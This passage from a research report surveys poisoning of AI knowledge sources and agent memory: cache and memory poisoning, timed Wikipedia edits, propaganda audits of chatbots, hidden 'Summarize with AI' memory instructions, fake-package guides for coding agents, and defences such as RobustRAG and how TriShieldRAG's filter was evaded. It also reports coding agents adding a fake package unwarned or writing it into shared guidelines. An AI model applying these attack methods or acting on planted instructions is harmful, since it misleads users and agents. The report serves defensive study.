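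An attacker can also target the cache directly, as *LaCache* (2026) describes. The attacker writes a question that leads the model to give a harmful answer but that the encoder treats as equivalent to a question other users will ask. The service saves the harmful answer and returns it to users who ask the ordinary question. The attacker only has to be a customer of the same service. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) points out that agents often use cached results to plan their next steps and choose tools, so one wrong answer can affect everything an agent does afterwards.

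Defences have done well in early tests. The method in *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) removes parts of a saved question to see whether it then matches the target better, and checks whether the removed text shaped the answer. It blocked 82.0% to 98.2% of poisoned entries across three classes of attack. It also blocked 5% of legitimate entries, which seems acceptable because the service can compute a fresh answer. *LaCache* reports that its defence stopped every attempt at one type of attack.

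### What remains after someone deletes the original

Memory systems make many copies of the information they store. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes a test in which a language model wrote 967 new memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. A fact could pass from a message into a summary, and then into a later summary, without the store recording these steps. Deleted text can also survive in search indexes, unused parts of the database and backups. One version of Mem0, a popular memory system, copied the old text of a deleted memory into a history table.

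*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) compared several ways of deleting information with a control in which nothing was deleted. Deleting only the original record left as much of the information in the summaries as deleting nothing. Rewriting the summary from cleaned records, dropping it, and replacing it with a marker each removed every trace the test could detect, with both models. Deletion can therefore work if the system can find every copy.

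That test concerned private information, as did *MemCut* (2026), which tried to delete 456 personal facts from several memory systems. After the systems deleted the message that disclosed a fact and everything derived from that message, assistants answered fewer questions about the fact correctly, but 85% to 99% of the facts could still be recovered from what was left. These figures probably overstate the problem for planted falsehoods, because a true fact about someone's life leaves traces in many unrelated conversations, while a false version number appears only where agents have used it.

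*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel et al., 2026) measured how often a poisoned memory produced copies. The researchers hid a malicious instruction in the first of a series of tasks and had one agent work through the series with each of five memory systems. When a system returned poisoned text during a later task, that text included copies written after the original in 18% to 40% of cases, depending on the system. The range was 37% to 63% when the researchers tailored the instruction to each system. Deleting only the original would have left those copies in place. The rates may differ for false facts, such as a wrong version number, because the study used malicious instructions.

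When Yu and colleagues withdrew the agents that had promoted the claim but left the false articles online, acceptance of the claim hardly fell. Corrections aimed at the specific claim worked better than general precautions. The interventions reduced acceptance from 84.4% to as little as 27.8%, but none eliminated it.

None of these studies deleted a planted fact from a shared store and then counted how many agents still acted on it. The evidence that copies survive is good, but it doesn't show how much harm they do. To remove the copies or roll back the store, a curator would need a record of which entries each agent had read before writing a new one.

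### Why many attempts fail

Ordinary use can weaken a memory-poisoning attack. In *MemoryDojo*, filling the memory with about 48 harmless conversations before the attack reduced its effect in all five memory systems. The agent then carried out the malicious instruction on no more than 5.3% of later tasks, and with Letta the rate fell from about 15% to zero. But even a low rate per task can make at least one success likely over a series of tasks. With Memora, the agent carried out the instruction at least once in 45% of the task series.

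Some published attacks also rely on memory systems with unusually few safeguards. *MemPoison* (2026) criticises earlier work for assuming that an agent stores everything it receives. Real systems often keep only what seems important, and may discard planted text or split it into separate entries. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), an earlier attack called Zombie Agents worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times, which simply removing duplicates would prevent. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that agents designed to write and retrieve memories more readily were easier to exploit.

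Removing duplicates offers little protection against a single false claim. Li and colleagues tested Mem0, which merges new entries with similar old ones. With one model, Mem0 merged 86% of the claims it admitted, but the reader still gave false answers 41% of the time, compared with 47% without merging.

The rule requiring an official source rejected 84% to 88% of false claims across the four models, and the reader gave a false answer in only 6% to 9% of runs. The rule also rejected more than half of the true claims, but the reader still found the right answer in 58% to 65% of the scenarios that had one, compared with 65% to 77% when the store admitted every claim. That tradeoff may be reasonable for a store of security-critical facts.

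Screening requests gave less consistent results against MINJA. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag risky requests. On one set of hospital data, it flagged 121 of 135 attack requests and only 3 of 50 ordinary ones. On another set, it flagged 34 of 50 ordinary requests, and with the shopping agent it missed more than half of the attacks.

In *I ran 22 memory-poisoning attacks against my AI agents' shared memory*, the developer calasdansketch reports that Monomem, their own shared memory for coding agents, stopped 20 of the attacks. This is weak evidence because the same person built the product and ran the test. The developer also admits a gap, which is more informative than the score. Monomem can mark the summary of a session in which an agent read outside material, but it doesn't catch an agent that rewrites outside text in its own words and saves it as an ordinary note. All five confirmations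 in the identity-client example are notes of this kind.

### No experiment has isolated the size of the fleet

No one appears to have published an experiment that varies only the number of agents reading a single false entry in a shared store. Li and colleagues always used six agents. Yu and colleagues found that acceptance varied with network size, but a larger network in their simulation can also produce more messages and articles, so the number of readers wasn't the only thing that changed.

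*TRACE* (2026) compared teams of 4, 8, 16 and 32 agents. In each team, only one member returned with old memories, some of them out of date but none deliberately planted. The paper's method for screening these memories kept accuracy at about 96% at every team size. A much larger simulation, cited in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), spread malicious instructions among up to a million agents, but through random conversations between pairs rather than a shared store.

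If agents only read the store, the share of them that a false entry misleads should stay about the same as the fleet grows. If they also write to it, that share could rise or fall, because more agents can add more false confirmations, but one of them is also more likely to check the registry and record the correct version. An experiment could measure which effect is stronger by planting the same false entry in stores shared by 5, 50 and 500 agents, with and without permission to write.

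## Poisoning attempts against public sources that AI systems read

Many AI systems already share sources that outsiders can write to, such as Wikipedia, the pages a search engine finds and public documentation for programmers. An attack on such a source does damage only if someone places a false entry there, an AI system retrieves it, the entry changes the system's answer, and somebody acts on that answer. Reports of real attempts usually cover only the early steps.

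### Timing an edit to a Wikipedia snapshot

Editors usually undo vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes. But Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that AI developers normally download snapshots of the whole encyclopedia instead of collecting articles from the live site. Wikipedia made these snapshots of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. If an attacker changes an article just before it is copied, the snapshot keeps the false version even if an editor undoes the change a minute later. The paper is about training data, but a knowledge store that imports snapshots has the same weakness. It would keep the false version until it loaded the next snapshot, up to 19 days later.

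The attacker has to know when the snapshot program will reach the article. A snapshot takes nearly a day, but the program works through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, and Wikipedia publishes the starting time. If the program reached an article six hours after the start last time, it will probably do so again. Carlini and colleagues could predict the moment to within about 30 minutes in most cases.

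The best time for an attacker to edit an article is just before it is copied into the snapshot, when editors have little time to undo the change. In 18 months of records, about 32% of the edits that editors undid had lasted more than an hour. From these figures, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker who edited every English Wikipedia article once could get false text into the snapshot for 6.5% of them. For other languages, the estimate ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

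The researchers made no edits, so these figures describe an opportunity rather than an attack. Wikipedia would block anyone who tried to change articles on that scale, but an attacker targeting only one article can repeat the edit until it gets through.

Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness. Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back while trusted editors correct it, but their paper doesn't report that Wikipedia did either. It reports changes only to collections of images, which an attacker could poison by buying expired web domains. Six of the ten collections the team studied began publishing a digital fingerprint of each image, so that anyone downloading it can tell whether it has changed. Fingerprints work for images that should stay the same, but not for a knowledge store that has to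 pick up updates.

False claims can also reach Wikipedia through the sources its articles cite, without careful timing. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), a joint investigation with the Finnish firm CheckFirst, found Wikipedia articles that cited pages from a group of pro-Russian websites.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. It published roughly 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English-language sites had only 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, suspected that the articles were meant for AI systems rather than people and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

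NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports that 33.6% of the 450 answers repeated the false claim, 48.2% refuted it and 18.2% did neither.

A month later, academic researchers found a much lower rate. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots 13 questions, several times each, from locations in Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported the false claim.

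Part of the gap comes from the prompts. NewsGuard asked about each claim in three ways: with a neutral question, one that assumed the claim was true, and a request designed to produce misinformation. It didn't publish separate results for the neutral questions. Each style of prompt produced 150 answers, and 151 answers in all repeated a claim, so the rate for neutral questions could be almost anything.

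One of NewsGuard's prompts was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", although Ukraine's president had never banned Donald Trump's social network. Six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim. The academic researchers instead asked "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), lists no answer to that question that cited a Pravda site. But leading questions can't explain all the false answers, because NewsGuard also asked neutrally whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, and four chatbots repeated that claim as fact.

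The studies also defined misinformation differently. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the false claim, even with a warning, whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. This difference probably explains less of the gap than the prompts do. If Alyukov and colleagues had counted every answer that cited a Pravda page as misinformation, their rate would have risen only from 5% to about 12%.

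The two studies agreed much more closely on how often the chatbots found the network's pages. About 12% of NewsGuard's answers linked to one, compared with 8% (34 answers) in the academic study. Only four of those 34 used the page to support the false claim. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to disinformation, but about a third presented the Pravda page as one of a set of conflicting reports.

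### Gaps in reliable coverage

Alyukov and colleagues concluded that data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, were a better explanation than successful manipulation for why chatbots cited the network, though they acknowledged that their sample was small. None of their three questions about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, led a chatbot to cite the network. All 34 citations came from the ten narrower questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Few reliable outlets had written about these claims, so a search would find little besides the network's articles.

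The distinction affects the remedy, since publishing reliable information would fill a data void but wouldn't remove false articles from training data. It matters less for an agent that searches the web, which may find a false page in a data void whether or not the page's author intended that. The current version of an obscure library could easily be such a void, with only a few pages mentioning it.

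AI systems also can't always read reliable coverage. FDD (2026), a US think tank, notes that many major news organisations charge for access or block AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. State media are usually free and open, so chatbots often send readers there instead.

The evidence that some propagandists intend to influence AI systems is stronger than the evidence that they succeed. International Intrigue, citing Bloomberg, reports on leaked documents in which a Kremlin-linked unit described creating 200,000 German web pages to steer AI systems' sources. But Alyukov and colleagues warn that such operations often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

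### Newer measurements

The most recent test is GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, published in October 2026. GDI deliberately asked two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly cover. Each model repeated the claim in about 70% of its answers.

Repeating a claim didn't always mean endorsing it. When the researchers asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude quoted the Russian defence ministry's claim but added that all the reports came from Russian state media and that it had found no independent confirmation. In one answer, Mistral simply said yes. Among answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers. Claude's result is therefore 70% if every repetition counts, or about 20%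 if only claims presented as true count.

The British think tank Demos published another large test in July 2026, using claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian organisation. The test covered 3,000 answers from five models, according to *AI Manipulation*, a page by Miller, who co-wrote the report. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, another 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% refuted them.

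| Test | Questions | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims, with neutral, leading and manipulative prompts | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | 33.6% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 yes-or-no questions, mostly on narrow claims | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026, as given by Miller | Claims from one Russian organisation | Supporting or amplifying the claim | 16.6% |
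| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little mainstream coverage | Repeating the claim at all | 70% (Claude), 71% (Mistral) |
| GDI, same answers | As above | Presenting the claim as true | About 20% (Claude), 34% (Mistral) |

These figures don't form a trend, because each test used different questions. flyingpenguin's blog post *Haversack of RAG* objects that Demos asked leading questions about made-up stories and didn't show that Russia had deliberately rigged the websites. In August 2026, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reported surprisingly good results on 30 questions about recent Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods. NPR developed those questions with NewsGuard, so the contrast with the 2025 audit isn't simply due to a different organisation choosing the topics.

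A link to a Pravda page also doesn't prove that the page changed the answer, because other pages may contain the same claim. GDI tested this by blocking 191 sites from Claude's searches. The block reduced the number of answers with those sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to one. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim was similar, with 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The test was too small to rule out a modest effect.

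The paper *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) nonetheless cites the 2025 audit's one-third figure as a reason for removing the network's sites from a new language model's training data. A system built on the model could still find the same pages in a web search.

### Changing an answer with one web page

The BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain tested a much simpler method by publishing a page on his own website that ranked him as the best hot dog eater among technology journalists. According to Gizmodo, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours, while Anthropic's Claude was harder to fool. Gemini and ChatGPT had therefore retrieved the page and changed their answers because of it, but nobody was hurt.

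The topic was an almost perfect data void, since nobody else had reason to rank journalists by how many hot dogs they can eat. The test shows that one page can be enough to mislead an AI system when no other source covers the topic, but not that one page could make it contradict a well-documented fact.

Germain also describes more serious examples in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Companies publish lists that rank their own product above its competitors, and ChatGPT repeats them. Some of what he found concerned health. A search engine shows readers which website makes a claim, so they can allow for the site's bias, but people who get the same claim from a chatbot often don't open the source.

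Companies can pay specialists to do this. Miller counts more than 50 firms that sell "generative engine optimisation", which means making content more likely to appear in AI systems' answers. Much of this is ordinary marketing, and a company that calls its own product the best hasn't necessarily made a false factual claim. But an agent that chooses suppliers from lists containing such claims could make a bad purchase.

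Gray (2026), in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*, describes a Reddit group whose members post falsehoods for AI systems to pick up. They once got the AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo to state that Trump had died of rabies. Even coverage as heavy as Trump's can have gaps, because before the hoax journalists would have had little reason to report that he did not have rabies. The false answer is a documented effect of the posts, but it was so easy to disprove that few people are likely to have acted on it.

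### Recommendations planted in an assistant's memory

Some companies try to influence an assistant's later answers by changing its memory. Microsoft (2026) found hidden instructions in the links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. The instructions tell the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. If the assistant saves such an instruction, that instruction may affect answers to unrelated questions weeks later.

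Microsoft identified more than 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries. Free tools can make them, so a company needs little technical skill. The count is good evidence that companies have placed these instructions on real websites. It doesn't measure how many users clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction or how many recommendations changed.

This is prompt injection rather than a false record, and it normally affects only the memory kept by the AI assistant of the person who clicks. But if a company's assistants share one memory, one employee's click could affect the recommendations everyone receives.

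### Public documentation for coding agents

LAP's audit of the documentation store Context Hub also measured how coding agents respond to Shmueli's two guides with the fake package, one for the payment service Stripe and one for Plaid, which connects apps to bank accounts. Agents running on three Anthropic models used the guides to set up projects, 80 times per model.

With Haiku, the smallest model, the agent added the fake package to the project every time and never warned the user. With Sonnet, it did so in 35 of 80 runs. It warned the user in 38 of the Sonnet runs, but in some of these it added the package anyway. An operator therefore can't assume that an agent will avoid a problem it notices.

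With Opus, the largest model, the agent never added the package to the code. But in 15 of the 40 Stripe runs, it wrote in the project's standing guidelines that the package was required. Other agents that work on the project read those guidelines, so the false claim could spread to them.

The instructions made the attack more likely to succeed because they told the agent to look up documentation in Context Hub and follow its setup steps. Many real developers might give similar instructions, but the audit doesn't measure how agents behave without them.

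The guides changed what the agents wrote, but the test was closed and nobody installed anything. In a real attack, someone could register the missing name on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, and upload malicious code under it. A developer who then installed the project's packages would run that code.

LAP also found that the public store's maintainers often accepted new documentation within hours but had not reviewed three proposed security fixes. A poisoned guide might therefore have been accepted quickly. The audit describes no real attack through Context Hub or Context7.

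### Why nobody knows how common these attacks are

The audits measure how often a chatbot repeats a false claim when someone asks about it, but not how often people ask. Suppose 20% of answers about planted claims present them as true. If one question in 100 concerns such a claim, one answer in 500 presents a planted claim as true. If only one question in 10,000 does, one answer in 50,000 does so. AI companies could use their own records to estimate how often people ask about these claims, and Alyukov and colleagues call on them to publish summaries of how people use chatbots.

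Auditors can test only for falsehoods they know about. NewsGuard took its 15 claims from its own catalogue of disproved stories, so a planted claim that had fooled everyone would not have been on the list. Companies also have little reason to publicise attacks on their own agents.

Many false edits disappear before anyone can record their effect. Judging by Carlini and colleagues' figures, about half of reverted edits on English Wikipedia last five minutes or less. Someone who looked at an article once a day at a random time would have about a 1 in 290 chance of seeing an edit that lasted five minutes. Researchers can still find the edit later in Wikipedia's public history, but the owner of an ordinary website can change a page and change it back without leaving a public record.

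Mistral's answers also varied when GDI asked it about Volnoye eight times, ranging from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact. A researcher who asked only once could have recorded either result.

Carlini and colleagues looked for past attacks by searching an image collection for websites that had changed both their owner and their pictures, as they would if an attacker had bought an expired domain. They found no malicious case, but they could easily have missed a small attack. Of the 5.6 million domains, 4.2 million contained at least one changed image, usually for innocent reasons, and the researchers could examine only a few thousand.

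Despite these gaps, real cases can answer questions that laboratory experiments leave open. Most experiments put the false document straight into the collection, whereas Germain's page first had to get through a real search system, and did so within a day. Real cases also show who chooses to attack, which an experiment can't. The attackers in Microsoft's count include ordinary companies looking for customers, and such companies may far outnumber spies or thieves.

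Operators of real systems also respond to poisoning attempts, which did not happen in the experiments. When Gizmodo later asked Google's AI search summary about hot dogs, it correctly answered that no prominent technology journalists were known for eating them competitively. One answer isn't enough to tell whether Google had fixed the general weakness or only removed an embarrassing example.

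## Defences for a shared store and how well they test

An operator who can't keep every false document out of a store can still limit how much one document influences an answer. One way is to have the model answer from each document separately and then take a vote.

### Answering from each document alone

In plain RAG the model reads all the documents together, so one persuasive text can discredit the rest. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, proposed a defence called RobustRAG that keeps the documents apart. For a multiple-choice question it works like this:

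1. The search returns ten documents.
2. The model answers the question ten times, reading one document each time. If a document doesn't help, it answers "I don't know".
3. A program counts the answers, and the most common one wins.

Each planted document can add only one vote. If the right answer leads the runner-up by more votes than there are planted documents, no planted text can change the result, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

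Suppose an agent asks which version of identity-client is current. Six of the ten retrieved documents give 4.2, an outdated one gives 4.1, and the three lowest-ranked give no version. An attacker plants three documents, which push out the three lowest-ranked. Version 4.2 still has six votes, and no other answer can get more than four, even if all three planted documents support 4.1. A fourth planted document also pushes out one of the six that give 4.2. The guarantee then no longer holds, because the vote could be five to five.

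Free-text answers are harder to count, because "4.2" and "the current release is 4.2" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from the answers, counts how many answers contain each one and drops the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the documents. With the paper's settings for short answers, a keyword stays if it appears in at least three answers or a fifth of them, whichever is fewer, not counting answers of "I don't know". In the example, it takes two planted documents to get 99.0.1 onto the list. The model would then see both version numbers without their counts and might choose the higher.

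Xiang and colleagues calculated how often the defence guaranteed a right answer when one of ten documents was planted. The share was 69% to 71% for multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% for short answers, and it fell to zero when the attacker controlled five of the ten. In tests, two known attacks succeeded at most 15% of the time against the defence, compared with 37% to 100% without it. The guarantee covers fewer questions than the defence handled in these tests because it must hold against every possible attack. Checking whether a question is covered requires the right answer and a set of clean documents, so an operator can estimate what share of questions the guarantee covers but can't tell whether it covers the one an agent is asking now.

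RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as plain RAG. It suits questions that a single document can answer. Finding the version of a library's successor takes two documents if one names the successor and the other gives its version.

### Successors to RobustRAG

Reducing answers to keywords loses information. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps the separate answers but uses them only to choose documents. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and a program finds the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If two groups are equally large, it picks the one with higher-ranked documents. The main model then reads the chosen documents in full.

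With GPT-4o-mini and a set of questions about current events, this method was right 76% of the time without an attack, compared with 71% for RobustRAG. When the top-ranked document contained a hidden instruction, the figures were 70% and 68%. The guarantee holds only if at most a fifth of the documents are malicious and the contradiction checker rarely errs. It also strengthens with the number of documents, and is weak for ten. A false claim could also get through if it contradicts none of the other documents. For example, a document stating that identity-client-v2 has replaced identity-client is compatible with one giving 4.2 as the latest version of identity-client.

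Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, compare small groups of documents instead of single ones. The method turns each possible group into a list of numbers and looks for the smallest region that contains more than half the groups. It then uses the group at the centre. For this to work, more than half the groups must contain no planted document:

C(K − e, n) > ½ C(K, n)

Here K is the number of retrieved documents, e the number of planted ones, n the size of each group, and C(K, n) the number of groups of n that K documents can form. Ten documents form 45 pairs. Two planted documents leave 28 clean pairs, which is enough, but three leave only 21. Larger groups reduce the number of planted documents the method can withstand, to just one for groups of three. In a test on MS MARCO with a fifth of the retrieved texts poisoned, accuracy was 71% and the attack success rate 1%. The theorem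 limits how far planted texts can shift the numbers that represent the chosen evidence, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures how each document changes the internal state of a second, smaller model as it processes the question, and removes documents whose effect differs from the majority's. The paper compares this method with others, including TrustRAG, which groups similar documents and prompts the answering model to settle conflicts using its own knowledge. The table shows the results on 100 Natural Questions items with one PoisonedRAG text among ten documents. The accuracy and attack figures are for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

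| Defence | Correct without an attack | Attack success rate | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 38% | 0.5 |
| RobustRAG | 67% | 6% | 3.2 |
| TrustRAG | 81% | 9% | 2.8 |
| RAGSentinel | 71% | 3% | 1.0 |

A difference of 3 points is only about three questions, so the ranking of the defences is uncertain. RAGSentinel more clearly reduced accuracy when there was no attack, from 86% to 72% for the same model on MS MARCO. An operator who expects few attacks might lose more correct answers to this defence than to attackers. TrustRAG avoids that loss here, but it relies on the model's training data including something about the subject, and that data won't include a company's private records.

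### Attackers who know the defence

In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) built a three-layer defence and then attacked it themselves. The first layer screens documents as they enter the store, the second ranks retrieved documents by trust, and the third has models from three companies vote on the answer. With five planted texts per question, the defence cut the PoisonedRAG attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 79% to 1%.

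Nearly all of the protection came from one check in the first layer, which looked for documents containing the exact question. When the researchers removed the question and gave each text an ordinary title, all 500 planted texts passed. The attack then succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% with no defence. The second layer ranked some planted texts above genuine ones. When the three models disagreed, the third layer discarded the least trusted document, which was sometimes the true one.

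The vote failed because the models all read the same retrieved texts, a problem for any vote over shared evidence. When all five texts were false, the models' agreement was 0.96 out of 1, and 99% of the answers were wrong. RobustRAG's votes instead come from different documents. Voting across models also takes up to six model calls per question instead of one.

RAGSentinel did better against attackers who knew its method. The most effective of three such attacks raised the attack success rate on HotpotQA from about 8% to 11%. But these attackers couldn't query the second model that the defence uses, and Quan and colleagues describe the stronger attack with that access as an open problem.

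An attack can also fail because it is weak. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested three attacks designed to evade a defence for a knowledge graph of building rules. None did better than an ordinary attack. However, one of the three could produce false text for only 32 of its 72 targets, and only one faced the layer it was meant to evade. Xu and colleagues found that few defences are tested against attackers who know about them.

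### Ten documents from one source

Guarantees based on voting assume a limit on the number of false documents, but an attacker's effort depends on the number of write paths they must compromise. Suppose the six documents that give version 4.2 all copy it from one release feed. An attacker who changes the feed changes all six votes. RobustRAG's theorem then no longer applies, because that one change gives the attacker control of more than half the documents.

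*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 news articles had a near-copy at another outlet in the same sample. It also tested whether language models treat copies as extra evidence, using false claims about invented people. Microsoft's phi4 accepted 21% of the claims after one report and 90% after three identical reports from different outlets. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every false claim when a note explained that the reports were reprints of one story, but it also rejected every true claim, so it seems to have treated the note as a warning rather than counting the reports as one.

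An obvious remedy is to find the copies and count each group once, but a rule that simply requires two sources is fragile. The researchers' detector recognised 92% of lightly edited copies. If an attacker publishes ten, the chance that it misses at least one is

1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 57%

and a missed copy looks like a second source. The attacker therefore gains by publishing more copies. Rewording works even better. The detector recognised none of 600 articles that three language models had rewritten.

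A second test compares names, numbers and dates instead of wording, since a rewritten article usually keeps them. It caught 81% to 91% of the rewrites and wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports. But it recognised only 17% of articles that journalists had based on a common source, because journalists add details of their own.

Metales and colleagues then inserted false claims into a stream of 15,084 real articles and showed phi4 only one report from each detected group. Phi4 accepted 57% to 67% of the false claims when it saw every report. With this filter, it accepted 9% of copied claims, 14% of reworded ones and 34% of those reworded with invented details. The filter also increased the share of true claims rejected, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for a smaller Llama model. The method doesn't stop an attacker who writes two false reports that don't copy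 each other.

A store's operator can record where each claim came from instead of guessing its origin from the text. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) offers a suitable rule, which traces each source to where its evidence originated and counts two sources as independent only if those origins differ. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) applies a similar rule to stores that several agents share, and raises a claim's grade only when separate chains of sources support it. The upgrade worked in all 104 cases of the paper's hardest test. That test used good sources that the researchers had labelled weak, so it doesn't show what happens when weak sources agree on something false.

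### Controlling who can write

Voting can't help when a store has only one record of a fact, so the operator has to protect the record itself. Of the four defence papers that Xu and colleagues found on this subject, two deal with provenance and access, and two with tracing false entries afterwards.

The simplest measure is to separate read access from write access. The operator can give agents the read-only connection that Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tested, and limit what each account that still has write access can change. For example, the job that copies the package registry could be allowed to change version numbers but not security approvals.

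Review before publication stops false entries that a reviewer can recognise, so it works best when the reviewer has something to compare an entry with. A reviewer can look up version 99.0.1 in the registry in a minute, but may have no way to check a colleague's note about an internal program. Review also has to cover edits, because otherwise an attacker can submit a true entry and alter it after approval.

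Signed provenance makes unauthorised changes to an entry or its history detectable. The author's software computes a short fingerprint of the entry and signs it with a private key, and an agent checks the signature before using the entry. Each edit needs its own signature and a link to the previous version. This would stop an intruder who can edit the database but has no key. It would not stop the methods thieves used against price oracles, which were a stolen key at Ostium and a faulty check at Bonzo Lend. An import job with a valid key will also sign whatever a compromised source gives it.

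### Tracking what an entry influences

Information-flow control labels each piece of data and copies the label to everything a program computes from it. An operator could label all unreviewed entries "untrusted" and forbid agents to install software named in untrusted data. If an agent copies a download address from an unreviewed entry, the address keeps its label and the installation tool rejects it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes CaMeL, a design that separates planning from data processing and checks such rules at every tool call.

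This gives firmer protection than a warning in the prompt because ordinary software enforces the rule, but the software tracks only direct flows. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) proves that its method can stop secrets from passing directly to places where they shouldn't go. The proof doesn't cover what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of actions, and the paper describes a rule against that as too restrictive to be practical. False entries can also affect an agent's choices indirectly. If an unreviewed note convinces an agent that an upgrade is unsafe, the agent may skip it without passing any untrusted data to a tool.

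*Cordon-MAS* (2026) uses a different kind of separation. One agent turns retrieved text into structured claims, another compares the claims, and the agent that writes the answer never reads the original text. This should weaken attacks that depend on persuasive wording, such as texts that dismiss every other source as outdated. It does little against a record that is already just a name and a false version number. Mohanty and colleagues say it takes three or four model calls in a row to answer each question.

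Labels also block legitimate work. A rule against acting on unreviewed data stops an agent from installing a genuine fix that nobody has reviewed yet. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measured how such rules affect systems of several agents and found that arranging the agents better recovers some of the lost usefulness, up to a limit. The rules don't help if an attacker gets a false entry labelled as trusted, for example by using an editor's account.

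### Detecting planted texts

Many defences look for signs that a text was planted. FilterRAG, for example, uses statistical differences between planted and genuine passages. Mohanty and colleagues point out that nobody tested it against an attacker who writes texts to avoid those differences.

Detectors fail under different conditions. *GuardRAG* (2026) looks for groups of suspiciously similar documents. According to the paper, the pattern may be too weak when the search returns only a few planted texts, and genuine documents that agree closely may look like a coordinated attack. In contrast, a detector in *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) failed when the attacker planted more texts. It relies on the search's ranking scores, and it caught 59 of 60 false answers with one planted text per question but none with five.

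Other tests give better results. The detector in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) cut the attack success rate on Natural Questions from 99% to 18% when there were ten planted passages for each genuine one. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reports that its filter still worked after GPT-4 or people reworded the planted texts. But rewording is a fairly weak form of evasion compared with the attack on TriShieldRAG, which succeeded by finding the one feature that its filter depended on.

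A defence can also cause new errors. Dahal and Xiong compared answers to the same questions with and without TrustRAG. Searching the answers for the attacker's claim showed no net benefit, because TrustRAG removed the claim from 20 answers and added it to 20 others. When they read these 40 pairs of answers, they confirmed 16 of the removals but only 6 of the additions. In the other 14, the defended answer mentioned the claim to question or reject it. A simple instruction to be careful with unreliable evidence raised the share of answers that endorsed the false claim from 35% to 61% on one set of questions and from 42% to 55% on another.

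Detectors of this kind have few signals to use in a structured database. For example, a record that gives the version as 4.3 has no unusual wording and doesn't form a group with other documents.

### A waiting period and what it costs

Optimistic oracles accept an answer only after a period in which anyone can dispute it. A knowledge store could likewise withhold each new entry from agents for 24 hours, and for longer if someone objects.

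Suppose 50 agents a day look up an entry, and a curator normally deletes a planted one after it has been visible for a day. Without a hold, each planted entry misleads 50 agents. If the store holds new entries for a day before agents can see them, and reviewers catch 80% of the planted ones in that time, the average falls to 10 agents per planted entry.

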